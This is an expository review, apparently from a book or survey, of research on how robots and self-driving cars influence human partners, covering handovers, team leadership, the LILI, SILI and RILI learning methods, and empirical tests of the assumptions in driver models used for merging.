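A robot can also influence a person by limiting their options. When a robot arm offers someone an object, the position of its gripper and the angle of the object determine which grasps the person can reach. In *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, Bestick, Pandya and colleagues model the person's choice much as Sadigh models a driver's. They assume that a grasp becomes exponentially less likely as the arm posture it requires becomes more uncomfortable.

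Suppose the model assigns a penalty of 1 to taking a mug from above and 3 to taking it from the side. It predicts that a person will take the mug from above 88 percent of the time. That may be inconvenient if they want to put it on a low shelf, which requires holding it by the side. If the robot hands over the mug with its gripper covering the top, only the side grasp remains. The robot has limited which grasps are available, though the person still chooses freely among them. Sagheb and colleagues count handovers of this kind as influence.

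This can make things easier for the person, but only if the robot knows what is comfortable for them. Bestick and colleagues measure discomfort by the squared distance of each arm joint from its most comfortable position, weighting some joints more heavily than others. These positions and weights differ between people, especially when age or injury limits their movement, so the robot updates its estimate of both after each handover.

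The robot can learn what a person finds comfortable passively, by always offering the object in the way it currently estimates is most comfortable, or actively, by choosing the offer from which it expects to learn the most. In simulations of a two-jointed arm, active learning was faster, and the passive robot failed to learn the joint weights accurately even after several handovers. Across the simulations and a user study, the benefit of active learning depended on which objects the robot had to hand over, and the active robot's offers were less comfortable for the person by a small but not trivial amount.

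People also perform better when they can tell early what the robot's movement will require of them. Keenan and Dessing (2025) found this in a virtual reality study, *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers*. Smooth motion helped too, mainly as the robot slowed down just before the person took the object. The researchers don't attribute this to the robot moving in a more human-like way in general.

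### Changing who leads a team

Keeping a separate belief about each person becomes impractical as the group grows. In *Influencing Leading and Following in Human-Robot Teams*, Li, Kwon and Sadigh have the robot estimate who is following whom and focus on the person with the most followers. In their main example, several players move around a two-dimensional plane and must gather at one of several goals, but only the robot knows which goal is worth the most.

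A neural network uses the movements of pairs of players to estimate the probability that one is following the other or heading for a particular goal. The robot links each player to their most likely leader, avoiding loops in which players follow each other. It then predicts how each of its possible moves would change these probabilities a few steps later, and picks the move most likely to send the influential player toward the best goal. In games with three human players, a network trained on simulated players identified leaders correctly 63 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for random guessing.

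Knowing who leads made little difference to the outcome, however. The researchers simulated 100 games with four players (the robot and three simulated people) for each method, and counted how often the team reached the best goal:

| Robot's method | 2 goals | 4 goals | 6 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence the player with the most followers | 57% | 32% | 19% |
| Influence the nearest player | 59% | 29% | 22% |
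| Go straight to the best goal and wait | 60% | 28% | 21% |
| Move at random | 55% | 24% | 20% |

Each figure comes from 100 games, so differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that going straight to the goal is a strong method, because it already shows the others where the robot wants them to go. They argue that their approach gains an advantage as the number of goals increases, but with six goals all the methods were within three points of each other.

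The robot did better at preventing agreement. When it tried to stop three simulated people from gathering at either of two goals, it delayed them for an average of 305 time steps by luring the nearest person away. A robot that moved at random delayed them for 209 steps, and one that got in a person's way delayed them for 231. But the simulated people were easy to lure away, because the researchers had programmed them to drift toward the center of the crowd, and the robot could move five times as far as them in each step.

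Li and colleagues tested the robot with real people only in a game of chase, where the players formed a chain and each tried to catch the next. The robot had to work out who was at the top of the chain and catch them. In games with three people, it spent an average of 231 time steps in contact with its target, compared with 137 for a robot that stayed near the middle of the group. This suggests the method can help a robot find the key person in a small group, but the games didn't test whether people would follow the robot to a better goal.

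## Rewarding a robot for keeping its partner's strategy constant

The table-carrying robot chose between two plans that its designers had written in advance, and it could see which one its partner was following. With many other robots, the designers may not know which strategies people use, and the robot may observe only its own movements and how well each encounter went. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) proposed LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), a method for such robots, in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*.

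The main example is a self-driving car that meets the same driver on every commute and tries to slow that driver down before roadworks. If the car brakes for no visible reason, the driver may brake too, but at the next encounter the driver goes around it. The car has learned that braking slows this driver, but this is no longer true. LILI assumes that the driver has a latent strategy, such as following the car or avoiding it. The strategy stays the same during one encounter but can change before the next, depending on what the car did.

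### Inferring a strategy the robot can't see

LILI trains two neural networks to work out the partner's strategy. The first, the encoder, turns a record of the last encounter (the robot's positions, actions and rewards) into eight numbers that represent the partner's strategy in the next encounter. The researchers can't check those numbers directly because nobody has a record of the true strategy.

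The second network, the decoder, checks the eight numbers indirectly. It uses them and the robot's actions in the next encounter to predict what the robot observed and how much reward it received. Training adjusts both networks until these predictions match what happened. The numbers have no preset meaning, but the predictions can be accurate only if the numbers capture whatever about the partner affects the robot's results.

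The robot also needs a policy that turns its position and the predicted strategy into an action. LILI trains this policy by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. The policy maximizes

Σ γ^*i* × (reward in encounter *i*)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later encounters count for less.

A robot that adds up its rewards across encounters can gain by influencing its partner. Suppose that finishing an encounter in an awkward position loses the robot 1 point but leads the partner to a strategy that earns the robot 2 extra points in the next encounter. A robot that treats each encounter separately would avoid the awkward position. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, finishing there gains 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 points overall, so LILI's robot chooses it.

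The same γ makes the robot somewhat short-sighted, since a point earned ten encounters later is worth only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* objects more broadly that earlier methods of influencing other learners consider only a limited number of changes in the others' behavior.

### A trapped target and an air hockey opponent

In one simulation, the robot chased a hidden target around a circle. The target moved a small step clockwise if the robot had finished the last encounter inside the circle, and counterclockwise if outside. The robot always started away from the circle's center, so some target positions were closer to it than others. It learned to alternate between finishing inside and outside the circle, which kept the target moving back and forth near the robot's starting point.

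A version of LILI that maximized the reward from each encounter separately also reached the target accurately, but had to follow it all the way around. A robot trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to go to the center every time. Its average reward was about −5.0, compared with −0.7 for LILI and −0.5 for a robot that was shown the target's position.

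LILI did worse when the target's behavior depended on a longer history. If the target reacted to where the robot had finished in most of the last 11 encounters, LILI's reward fell to about −4.5, little better than SAC's. Xie and colleagues expect people to rely on short histories because human memory and reasoning are limited.

The researchers then had two real robot arms play air hockey. The striker could shoot left, right or down the middle, and always aimed away from where the blocker had last moved. LILI blocked 91 percent of the last 100 shots, compared with 44 percent for SAC. The blocker also received a bonus for stopping shots on the left. LILI drew 41 percent of shots to that side, while against the version without influence, the striker shot in all three directions equally often. The striker never shot in the same direction twice in a row, so at most half of its shots could have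 gone left.

Xie and colleagues had planned to test this influence on people, but the full version of LILI was too brittle because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when a person's aim was slightly off. They instead tested the version without influence against one expert player who had practiced for ten minutes. This version blocked 29 of 40 shots, and SAC blocked 18. According to the Stanford AI Lab, the player followed the same pattern as the robot striker. The test therefore shows that the robot could anticipate a person who followed a known pattern, but not that it could influence one.

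### A bonus for a partner who doesn't change

LILI has to learn how its partner switches between strategies as well as how to respond to each one. If the partner has eight strategies, the robot must learn eight responses and the rules for switching. If the partner keeps to one strategy, the robot needs only one response. In *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) therefore reward the robot for keeping its partner's strategy the same, a method they call SILI (Stable Influencing of Latent Intent). (This is a different group from Wang, Lyu and Dolan, who wrote the probing study.)

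Their example is two volleyball teammates who both hesitate when the ball falls between them. One player could try to learn exactly when the other will go for the ball, but it is easier to step back every time, so that the other learns to take it. Always stepping back makes the first player easier to predict, which makes the teammate easier to predict too.

The method needs a measure of how much a strategy has changed. If *z*ⱼ is the partner's strategy in encounter *j*, and *d* is a measure of distance between strategies, then two consecutive strategies are pairwise ε-stable when

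*d*(*z*ⱼ₊₁, *z*ⱼ) < ε

The definition of stability compares only consecutive encounters, so it allows slow drift. With ε = 0.1, a strategy that moves 0.05 in the same direction each time counts as stable, even though it moves a full unit over 20 encounters. The researchers suggest that future work measure change over a longer period.

The stability reward penalizes the distance between the last two strategies:

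R_stable = −*d*(*z*ⱼ, *z*ⱼ₋₁)

The robot then maximizes a weighted average of this and its ordinary reward for the task:

R_total = (1 − β) · R_task + β · R_stable

If β is 0, only the task counts, and if it is 1, only stability does. The experiments mostly used 0.5.

Because the robot can't observe the partner's strategy, it uses the encoder's estimates to calculate the distance between strategies. If the encoder gave every strategy the same code, the robot would get a perfect stability reward even if the partner's strategy kept changing. The decoder discourages this because it couldn't predict the robot's results from a code that never varied.

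Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of code. One places strategies on a continuous scale and measures change as the straight-line distance between them. The other sorts strategies into categories, so the stability reward is 0 if the category stays the same and −1 if it changes. Categories usually worked better, because small errors in the continuous estimates made the reward noisy. In one task, the researchers skipped the estimates and told the robot whether its partner's strategy had changed.

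### Seven tasks with simulated partners

The researchers tested SILI in seven simulated tasks. In each, the partner followed a rule that gave the robot some way to keep its strategy constant:

| Task | What the robot tries to do | How it can keep the partner's strategy constant |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, three goals | Get close to a hidden partner | Finish outside the circle |
| Circle, eight goals | The same, with more hiding places | Finish outside the circle |
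| Circle, continuous | The same, with infinitely many hiding places | Finish outside the circle |
| Circle, unequal goals | The same, starting near two hiding places where the partner won't stay | Hold the partner at a more distant one |
| Driving | Pass a slower car without a collision | Move into the left lane early |
| Robot arm | Reach for the object the partner has chosen | Finish with the arm above a set height |
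| Speaker-listener | Reach a goal that the partner names in an unknown code | Pass close to the partner |

They compared SILI with LILI, SAC, and a robot shown its partner's true strategy. Another robot, called Stable, had β set to 1 and so ignored the task. The last used SMiRL, an existing method that rewards a robot for staying in familiar situations. SMiRL differs from SILI when a partner alternates between two strategies. Both strategies soon become familiar, so SMiRL barely penalizes the switching, while SILI reduces the robot's reward at every switch.

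The robot using SILI earned about as much task reward as the robot that was shown the true strategy. In the task with unequal goals, it kept its partner at the more distant hiding place, while robots using the other methods chased the nearby ones.

In the driving task, both cars had to leave the center lane because of a hazard ahead. If the robot car moved left early enough, the other driver chose the right lane at the next encounter. Otherwise, the other driver cut into whichever lane the robot car had last used to pass. Only SILI learned to avoid every collision, by always passing early on the left so that the other driver always went right.

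The result of the speaker-listener task is more surprising, because SILI did better than the robot that was shown the true strategy. The speaker's strategy was its code for which word stood for which goal. If each of three goals has its own word, there are six possible codes. A robot that is told which code is in use must still learn what the words mean in all six, and the code could change partway through an encounter. SILI kept the code the same by making a detour past the speaker, so it had to learn only one.

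SILI found the detour after about 250 encounters. LILI found it after about 1,250 but gave it up, because the detour lowered its task reward before it had learned to benefit from the constant code. SILI's stability reward made the detour worthwhile during that period. This was also the task in which the researchers told the robot when the strategy changed, so SILI's stability reward had none of its usual estimation errors.

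### What a constant partner costs

A stability reward can also lead the robot to accept a worse task result. Suppose a robot can track a partner whose strategy changes, which scores −2 on the task and −1 on stability, or keep the partner's strategy constant, which scores −2.5 on the task and 0 on stability. If stability has weight β and the task has weight 1 − β, the total for tracking is −2(1 − β) − β = −2 + β, and the total for keeping the strategy constant is −2.5(1 − β) = −2.5 + 2.5β. Keeping the strategy constant has the higher total when β is above 1/3.

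| β | Total for tracking | Total for holding still |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | −2.50 |
| 1/3 | −1.67 | −1.67 |
| 0.5 | −1.50 | −1.25 |
| 0.8 | −1.20 | −0.50 |

At β = 0.5, the robot keeps its partner's strategy constant and scores half a point lower on the task each time. In general, it will give up as much as β / (1 − β) points of task reward for each point of stability, which is 1 point at β = 0.5 and 4 points at β = 0.8.

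According to Wang and colleagues, stabilizing shouldn't reduce task reward in the long run if the robot can hold the partner at a strategy that is at least as valuable to the robot as any other. A strategy's value is the reward the robot could earn once it had learned its best response. The example breaks this condition if the strategies the robot gives up are each worth −2 and the one where it can hold the partner is worth −2.5. Most of the simulated tasks met the condition by design, because every strategy was equally valuable to the robot.

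Their main argument for the stability reward is that it makes learning easier. The score of −2 in the example is for a robot that has already learned to track its partner. If the robot still tracks its partner poorly after 1,000 encounters and scores −4, keeping the partner's strategy constant, which scores −2.5, is better for the task as well. Whether stability improves the task score therefore depends on how well the robot could learn to track its partner in the time available, which its designers may not know when they choose β.

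The researchers varied β in the circle task with three goals. Task reward was highest when β was between about 0.4 and 0.8. With less weight on stability, the robot didn't learn to keep its partner's strategy constant, and with more, it neglected the task. They found that starting with a high β and lowering it during training can help, because the robot first learns to stabilize its partner and then concentrates on the task. In the example above, lowering β below 1/3 would also remove the incentive to settle for −2.5. But a robot that has spent its training with a constant partner may have had little practice at tracking a changing one.

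R_total doesn't include the partner's own reward, so the robot gets the same bonus whether its partner is content with the strategy or has merely stopped trying to change it.

All seven partners were simulated and followed rules that allowed the robot to stabilize them. The air hockey striker's rule didn't allow this, because the striker changed direction after every shot. SILI could at best have made those changes smaller. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can't always stabilize its partner, and that how to stabilize people is still an open question.

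### Partners who react by different rules

LILI and SILI both assume that every partner reacts to the robot by the same fixed rule. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) drops this assumption because people differ and a person may change how they react. Its method, Robustly Influencing Latent Intent, has no stability reward. The robot trains with several partners and works out which rule the current one is following.

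The robot can't predict where its partner will hide next from a single encounter, because partners react differently to the same outcome. If the robot finishes outside the circle, one partner would move clockwise and another would stay put. The robot has to see how its current partner reacts, so RILI's encoder reads the last four encounters instead of one. During training, the partner had a 1 percent chance of switching to another rule after each encounter, and the robot wasn't told when the partner switched.

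The researchers tested RILI in simulated circle, driving and robot arm tasks, each with three partners. One followed a rule from the LILI experiments, another followed a rule from the SILI experiments or a similar one, and the third ignored the robot. The third partner is a useful addition because the robot can learn to predict it but can't influence it. RILI performed better on average than LILI, SILI and SAC.

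When a partner follows an unfamiliar rule, a version called RILI-Transfer keeps its learned policy and retrains only the encoder and decoder. It takes 10 to 80 varied examples of its past behavior, uses the decoder to predict how much reward each would earn with the new partner, and repeats the one with the highest prediction. In simulation, this was faster than training from scratch or continuing to train everything. It can fail if none of the robot's past behavior suits the new partner.

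RILI can detect that a partner's rule has changed, but it doesn't predict how its own actions will change that rule. Sagheb and colleagues later found that a similar method without such predictions influenced simulated people less often than one that made them.

### Building towers with people

Parekh and colleagues then compared RILI-Transfer with SILI in a study with 18 people. A robot arm pushed four colored blocks across a table, some farther than others, and the person stacked them. The robot received the most reward when the person built one particular tower, but nobody told the person which one. If someone always puts the nearest block at the bottom, the robot can get that tower by pushing the block that belongs at the bottom closest to them.

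The researchers expected most people to build from the bottom up, so they assigned them other rules. Six people built from the top down, six from the middle out, and six from the ends in. Both robots had trained with simulated partners that built from the bottom up, from the top down or from the middle out, but never from the ends in. Each person built 35 towers with one of the robots.

Over the last five towers, RILI-Transfer earned significantly more reward than SILI (F(1, 88) = 72.06, p < 0.001), and its rewards were higher with all three groups, including the one with the unfamiliar rule. SILI often pushed all four blocks to about the same distance. People then had no nearest block to start from, so they built more or less at random.

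The test seems to have counted towers rather than people, judging by the 88 in the brackets. If the groups were equal, only nine people worked with each robot, and only three of them followed any one rule. The study shows that RILI-Transfer can discover a rule and use it to get its target tower, but the researchers told people how to respond to the blocks, so it is weaker evidence about people who choose their own way of reacting. The study also used a single task, and SILI's poor result there doesn't rule out a stability reward working where people naturally settle into habits.

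### Fifteen thousand rounds of tag

Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, extended RILI and tested it with people who had more freedom. They compared it with LILI but not SILI, both because LILI had done better in pilot tests with simulated people and because their tasks called for people to keep changing strategy, which SILI is designed to prevent.

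In the first study, 22 people played tag on a screen. They chose hiding places around a circle, and the robot tried to reach them without seeing where they were. In early trials, everyone fled to the opposite side, so the researchers limited each move to a quarter of the circle. The robot started with no training and kept learning from one person to the next, for 15,000 rounds with each method. It caught a person if it finished within half the circle's radius of them. The robot made 37 percent more catches with RILI than with LILI (p < 0.001).

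A robot can catch people more often by guessing better where they will hide, without influencing them. To look for influence, the researchers counted how often people hid in the upper half of the circle, which was closer to the robot's starting point. In the last 1,000 rounds, people hid there significantly more often with RILI than with LILI (p < 0.001). This suggests the robot had learned to steer them toward places it could reach easily. But each person played about 680 rounds with each method, so those 1,000 rounds came from only about two people.

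Few companies could ask their workers for thousands of practice rounds, so the robots in the second study first trained on 10,000 simulated encounters. Eleven people then chose from five colored blocks while a robot arm tried to choose the same color without seeing their choice. Each person played 30 rounds with each method. RILI matched more blocks than LILI for ten of the eleven people. The exception had accidentally used a different pattern with each robot.

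LILI reached for the middle block 86.7 percent of the time, while the people working with it chose that block only 33.6 percent of the time. The robot's reward depended on how close its gripper came to the person's block, so the middle was the safest choice when it couldn't tell what the person would do. Two participants liked to copy the robot's last choice, and with LILI they ended up choosing the middle block too. LILI's consistent choice had made them predictable without a stability reward. Even so, RILI matched these two people's choices more often than LILI did.

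Parekh and Losey also give a mathematical guarantee for people the robot hasn't met. It applies to costs scaled from 0 to 1, and to a robot that has trained with *N* people and then stopped learning. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average cost with new people ≤ average cost with the *N* people + √[(*K* + ln(2√*N* / δ)) / 2*N*]

where *K* measures how far training has moved the robot's estimates of strategies and rules from their starting point. Even if *K* were zero, a robot trained with 40 people could do up to 0.26 worse with new people at 95 percent confidence, which is a quarter of the whole scale. With 1,000 people, the margin would shrink to 0.06. In simulations with 10 to 40 partners, the robot's actual cost stayed below the limit. The guarantee holds only if the new people come from the same population as the first *N*, so it wouldn't cover a robot that trained with students and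 then went to work in a factory.

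## Tests of the assumptions about human reactions

The 2016 planner makes four assumptions about the human driver: that the driver can foresee the car's plan, that the driver chooses the best response under a reward function available to the car, that one reward function fits all drivers, and that the car moves first. The ten people in Sadigh's simulator reacted roughly as intended, which shows that the plans can work but not that the assumptions are true. Other researchers have since compared the assumptions with recorded traffic and with pairs of people driving together in a simulator.

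### Foreseeing the car's plan

Sadigh argues that a driver can work out the car's plan from its recent movements, because the planner looks only a short time ahead. This is plausible when the car carries on as before, but less so when it suddenly speeds up to claim a gap, because its earlier movements gave no sign that it would.

*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) simulates such a case. A human-driven car and a robot car are each 15 meters from the point where their paths cross. The human is traveling at 8 meters per second and the robot at 5, so the human would arrive first. Both cars normally follow a standard driving formula, with some random variation, and the one that would arrive later gives way. Here the robot car instead accelerates hard to 10 meters per second.

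The researchers compared two predictions of what the human does. For the first, they used only encounters in which a robot car following the formula happened to take this path. In these, the human always yields and the cars never collide. For the second, they made the robot car take the path regardless of what the human does. The human then brakes much later or doesn't yield at all, and the cars can collide.

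The predictions differ because a car following the formula rarely accelerates hard unless the other car has already slowed. Selecting encounters with hard acceleration therefore also selects those in which the human slowed early, as if the human had known the plan in advance. Tang and colleagues call the first kind of prediction conditional and the second interventional.

*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) says a planner needs an answer to the question "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" But a model trained to match recordings learns what B did when somebody took action X, which may differ from what B will do if the planner takes it.

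Tang and colleagues looked for this problem in Trajectron++, a neural network that was trained on real traffic to predict vehicles' paths and can take the car's own future path as an input. They split six seconds of that path into three equal parts and measured how much each part improved the prediction for the first two seconds. The second and third parts should contribute nothing, because what the car does later can't affect where others are in those two seconds. But each contributed about a third as much as the first. When the researchers blocked the input that gave the network the whole path at once, the contribution of the later parts fell almost to zero.

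Blocking it also made the network look worse on one common measure, the probability the network had assigned to what really happened. The original network improved this score by 13.4 percent over a version that ignored the car's path, while the corrected network improved it by only 4.8 percent. A developer who relied on that score would choose the flawed network. The later parts changed the average position error by only about half a centimeter each, and Tang and colleagues expect the bias to matter mainly in the small share of traffic where vehicles interact closely. The test does not show how many crashes the flaw would cause.

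The usual fix is to predict one step at a time, so that the modeled driver reacts to where the car is now rather than where it will go next. *Prediction by Anticipation* (2020) already did this. *INTERACT* (2026) adapts an accurate existing model in a similar way without retraining it.

### Why recorded merges overstate yielding

Another bias comes from how human drivers choose when to merge, and predicting step by step doesn't remove it. Suppose 100 drivers are each following another vehicle in the lane a car is trying to enter. Half are courteous and yield 95 percent of the time when someone merges ahead of them. The others yield 20 percent of the time. Human drivers are good at telling them apart, so they merge ahead of 80 percent of the courteous drivers but only 10 percent of the others.

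| | Courteous | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers in the lane | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Human drivers merge ahead of | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Of these, yield | 38 | 1 | 39 (87%) |
| Would yield if a car merged ahead of everyone | 47.5 | 10 | 57.5 (57.5%) |

In the recordings, drivers yield in 87 percent of merges, but only 57.5 percent will yield to a car that merges regardless of who is behind it. If a merge gains the car 10 points when the driver yields and loses it 20 when the driver doesn't, the recorded rate implies an average gain of about 6 points per merge, but the car will lose an average of 2.75.

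Developers could correct the figure if the recordings showed which drivers were courteous. They would estimate how often each group yields, then weight the results by the group's share of all drivers, which gives (0.95 + 0.20) / 2 = 57.5 percent. But the human drivers may have relied on a glance or a gesture that no camera recorded. In that case, even the first moment of a recorded merge is evidence that the driver behind was courteous, so a step-by-step model learns the same inflated figure. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues more generally that adding an action to a predictive model doesn't establish how others would respond to an action nobody took.

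The recordings also contain only five merges ahead of less courteous drivers, too few for a reliable estimate. A planner that searches for promising maneuvers may well pick one that human drivers avoided. Tang and colleagues recommend a separate check for plans unlike anything in the training data. Nudging drivers at random would also help, because their character then couldn't affect which of them get nudged.

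Some designers knowingly accept a similar error. The planner in *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) predicts what a driver would do if the self-driving car weren't there, then attributes any difference from the driver's actual behavior to the car. The paper acknowledges that the driver may be braking for someone three cars ahead, but describes the approximation as useful. It could still lead the self-driving car to rely on a reaction from a driver who hasn't noticed it.

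### Choosing the best response

The planner also assumes that drivers maximize a reward function and that engineers can learn this function from recordings. This approach is appealing because one formula can cover many maneuvers, including ones that nobody programmed. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, tested whether such a model reproduces real driving. They rebuilt the driver model from Sadigh's planner using its public code. The model scored speed, position in the lane, staying on the road and distance from other vehicles.

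Their data came from HighD, a collection of drone recordings of German highways. They used 5,581 single lane changes to the left. They excluded changes to the right because German drivers must return to the right lane when it is free, and the reward function has no term for that rule.

The researchers tried to learn a separate set of weights from each lane change. This failed for 2,302 of them, or 41 percent. In nearly all the failures, the procedure seemed to be heading toward a positive reward for departing from the driver's preferred speed, which it couldn't handle. For the remaining 3,279, they put a simulated driver with the learned weights in the real driver's starting position. They also told it exactly where the surrounding vehicles would go. Every real driver had changed lanes safely, but most of the simulated drivers did something else:

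| Simulated driver's behavior | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the vehicle ahead | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

Even when simulated drivers changed lanes successfully, they followed the vehicle ahead more closely than real drivers did. They were 0.85 seconds behind it on average when they crossed into the next lane, compared with 1.05 seconds for real drivers.

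Many of the collisions happened because the model penalized being near another car without considering whether the gap was shrinking. Suppose a driver moves into the left lane 10 meters from another car going at the same speed. The model gives this the same penalty as being 10 meters from a car and approaching it at 5 meters per second, when a collision is two seconds away. It can fit the real driver's choice only with a low weight on avoiding collisions. A simulated driver with that weight may stay in its lane and hit the slower vehicle ahead. More recordings wouldn't fix this, so Siebinga and colleagues suggest penalizing a short time to collision instead of a short distance.

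The test gave the model an advantage by supplying perfect forecasts of other vehicles, but put it at a disadvantage by letting the simulated drivers plan only five video frames, or 0.2 seconds, ahead. A car at the average speed of about 30 meters per second travels 6 meters in that time, so a driver may brake too late under almost any reward function. The results are therefore strong evidence against this version of the model, but weaker evidence against the idea that drivers maximize a reward. The study also covered ordinary lane changes and did not test how drivers react to a car that nudges.

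Sadigh proposed a different safeguard, which allows for errors in the learned reward function. It searches for human actions that stay within a set margin of that function but would make the car's plan unsafe.

### Good enough until something changes

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) later looked more directly at whether drivers keep optimizing during a merge. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, nine pairs of people drove toward a point where two lanes became one. Each person saw both cars from above and controlled only the accelerator and brake. They had to keep their initial speed of about 10 meters per second but avoid a collision, and neither had the right of way. Each pair drove 11 combinations of starting position and speed ten times, for 990 merges in total.

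A driver who continuously maximized a reward would keep making small adjustments. If the reward penalized the squared difference from a preferred speed, as Sadigh's does, a graph of the driver's speed would be curved. The participants' graphs were straight lines with sharp corners, because people held a steady level of acceleration or braking, then abruptly chose another. The researchers conclude that drivers pick a plan that is good enough and keep to it until it no longer works, a strategy known as satisficing.

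A driver who behaves like this may not react when a car starts to nudge, then brake firmly a second later. If the car's software predicts a gradual response, it could treat the delay as a refusal and stop nudging, or overestimate the driver's willingness to yield because of the sudden braking.

### One reward function for everyone

The first planner used weights learned from one person's driving. Sadigh defended this choice by arguing that those weights were enough to influence other people. The German highway test shows that giving each driver their own weights doesn't help much if the reward function measures the wrong things.

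In the merging experiment, individual differences had little effect on who went first. The researchers measured each car's projected lead, which is how far ahead it would be at the merge point if neither driver changed speed. Each extra meter multiplied the odds of going first by about three. For the same projected lead, driving 0.8 meters per second faster divided the odds by about 15, mainly because the faster car usually approached from behind. In ten conditions, the cars started at different positions, different speeds or both. In five of those, the car on the same side went first in every collision-free merge, whichever pair was driving.

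Siebinga and colleagues therefore warn against inferring drivers' characters from traffic recordings. Some researchers had labeled drivers "courteous" if they let a merging car in and "rude" if they passed it first, but the courteous drivers may have just been further back. If the same is true of the 100 drivers in the example above, the 87 percent would be just as misleading, but the car could correct it by measuring positions and speeds, which is much easier than judging character.

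People differed more in how much they did to avoid a collision. In one pair, the driver on the left made nearly all the adjustments, while the driver on the right barely changed speed. This difference matters when a self-driving car needs someone to open a gap, because the car may correctly predict that it will go first but wrongly predict that the other driver will brake.

### Who moves first

Making the car the leader gives the planner a single prediction of the driver's response. In Sadigh's description of the physics, both cars act at the same time, and the leader-follower order applies only when the planner predicts that response.

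The participants in the merging experiment didn't take turns either. In most merges, both reacted as soon as they gained control, typically with one accelerating and the other braking. They could watch both cars beforehand and usually formed compatible ideas about who should go first without any signal. So when the starting positions clearly favor the self-driving car, it may not matter much that the planner treats it as the leader, since the human driver would probably yield anyway.

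The assumption that the human driver will yield is riskier when neither side has an advantage. When the cars were level and at the same speed, each side went first about half the time, and pairs took longest to resolve the conflict. This condition also had the most collisions, five in 90 merges, but the other conditions had between one and four, so the difference may be due to chance. A planner that always treats its own car as the leader would expect the driver to yield here, but the driver may already be accelerating.

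Fisac and colleagues relax this assumption by using half-second turns, and He and colleagues do so by using uncertain roles. Neither group tested its method on real drivers in the studies described earlier.

The merging experiment also has limits. Participants could not steer, the view from above made speeds easier to judge, and each person merged with the same partner 110 times. Partners may have learned each other's habits, which could partly explain why they agreed so readily.

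### A driver model based on risk

The same researchers, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, then built a model that drops most of these assumptions. They describe it in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023), and a journal published the final version as *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers’ behavior* (2024).

Each simulated driver starts with a plan that balances comfort and speed. The driver watches how the other car moves and forms a belief about where it will be over the next few seconds, then compares the plan with this belief to get the probability of a collision. If the probability rises above the driver's personal threshold, the driver makes a new plan. If it stays below a lower threshold for long enough, the driver returns to normal driving. Both drivers do this at the same time, and neither needs to know the other's plan or reward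 function.

Differences in personal thresholds explain why some people do more than others to avoid a collision. Suppose one driver acts when the risk of collision reaches 20 percent and another acts at 40 percent. If the first driver brakes and the risk falls, the second never has a reason to act. But the second driver would brake first if paired with someone who acts at 60 percent. So whether someone yields depends on the other driver's threshold as well as their own.

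The researchers simulated the same 990 merges:

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 28 | 29 |
| Average gap at the merge point | 4.5 m | 4.8 m |

The model also reproduced the straight-line speed graphs and the effect of a projected lead on who went first, but it underestimated the effect of speed differences. In one condition, a simulated driver came to a complete stop in two of ten merges, which none of the people ever did. This driver had first accelerated, then braked when the other driver had already started to brake in response.

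The model fits the data well, but the researchers haven't shown that it can predict the behavior of a new driver, or a merge that involves steering and traffic rules. They set each driver's thresholds using the same merges they compared the model with, and chose ten other parameters by hand. The model also still involves some optimization, because its drivers look for the most comfortable plan whenever they replan, though they replan only when the risk requires it.

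### When replanning comes too late

A planner may not need an accurate driver model, because it replans constantly and can abandon many wrong predictions before they do harm. Siebinga and colleagues accept that an inaccurate model can be "good enough" if the car stays safe despite the model's errors. They argue that designers should then establish how large an error each planner can tolerate. Their study couldn't do this because it tested the driver model without a planner.

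Replanning helps only while the car can still avoid a collision. Suppose the car has moved into a lane 12 meters ahead of a driver who is going 4 meters per second faster. If neither reacts, they will collide in 3 seconds. The car takes 1 second to detect that the driver isn't braking, including up to half a second waiting for its next plan, and another 1.5 seconds to steer back. It is therefore out of the lane half a second before the collision would have happened.

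If the driver is approaching 6 meters per second faster, the car has only 2 seconds and can't get out in time. Planning every tenth of a second instead of every half second would save at most 0.4 seconds, so getting out would still take at least 2.1 seconds. The car could avoid this collision only by not moving in.

Replanning updates the positions of the cars but not necessarily the driver model. If the model predicts that any driver will brake immediately, each new plan will assume that braking is about to start. In simulations by Fisac and colleagues, a planner of this kind kept replanning but still cut in too early and caused a collision. The car therefore also has to revise its estimate of the driver while it can still turn back.

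### Merging successfully, but unpredictably

Simulated drivers can't show how real people experience such a planner. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) observe that most tests focus on the car's performance, often without human drivers. They propose a framework that covers whether the car can handle the interaction, how much effort it demands from the driver, how it affects the driver's sense of safety and trust, and how the driver interprets its behavior.

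They applied it to Sadigh's planner, with more realistic steering and retuned reward weights. Ten pairs of people wore virtual-reality headsets and drove in a merging scenario, sometimes on the highway and sometimes on the ramp. The researchers told each pair that they would meet only each other, but in half the trials the other car was self-driving. The cars had different colors so that people could describe them afterward.

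| Area | What the researchers measured | Result with the self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Collisions | 3% of trials, compared with 1% between people; not a significant difference |
| Effort | Time spent looking at the other car | Significantly longer |
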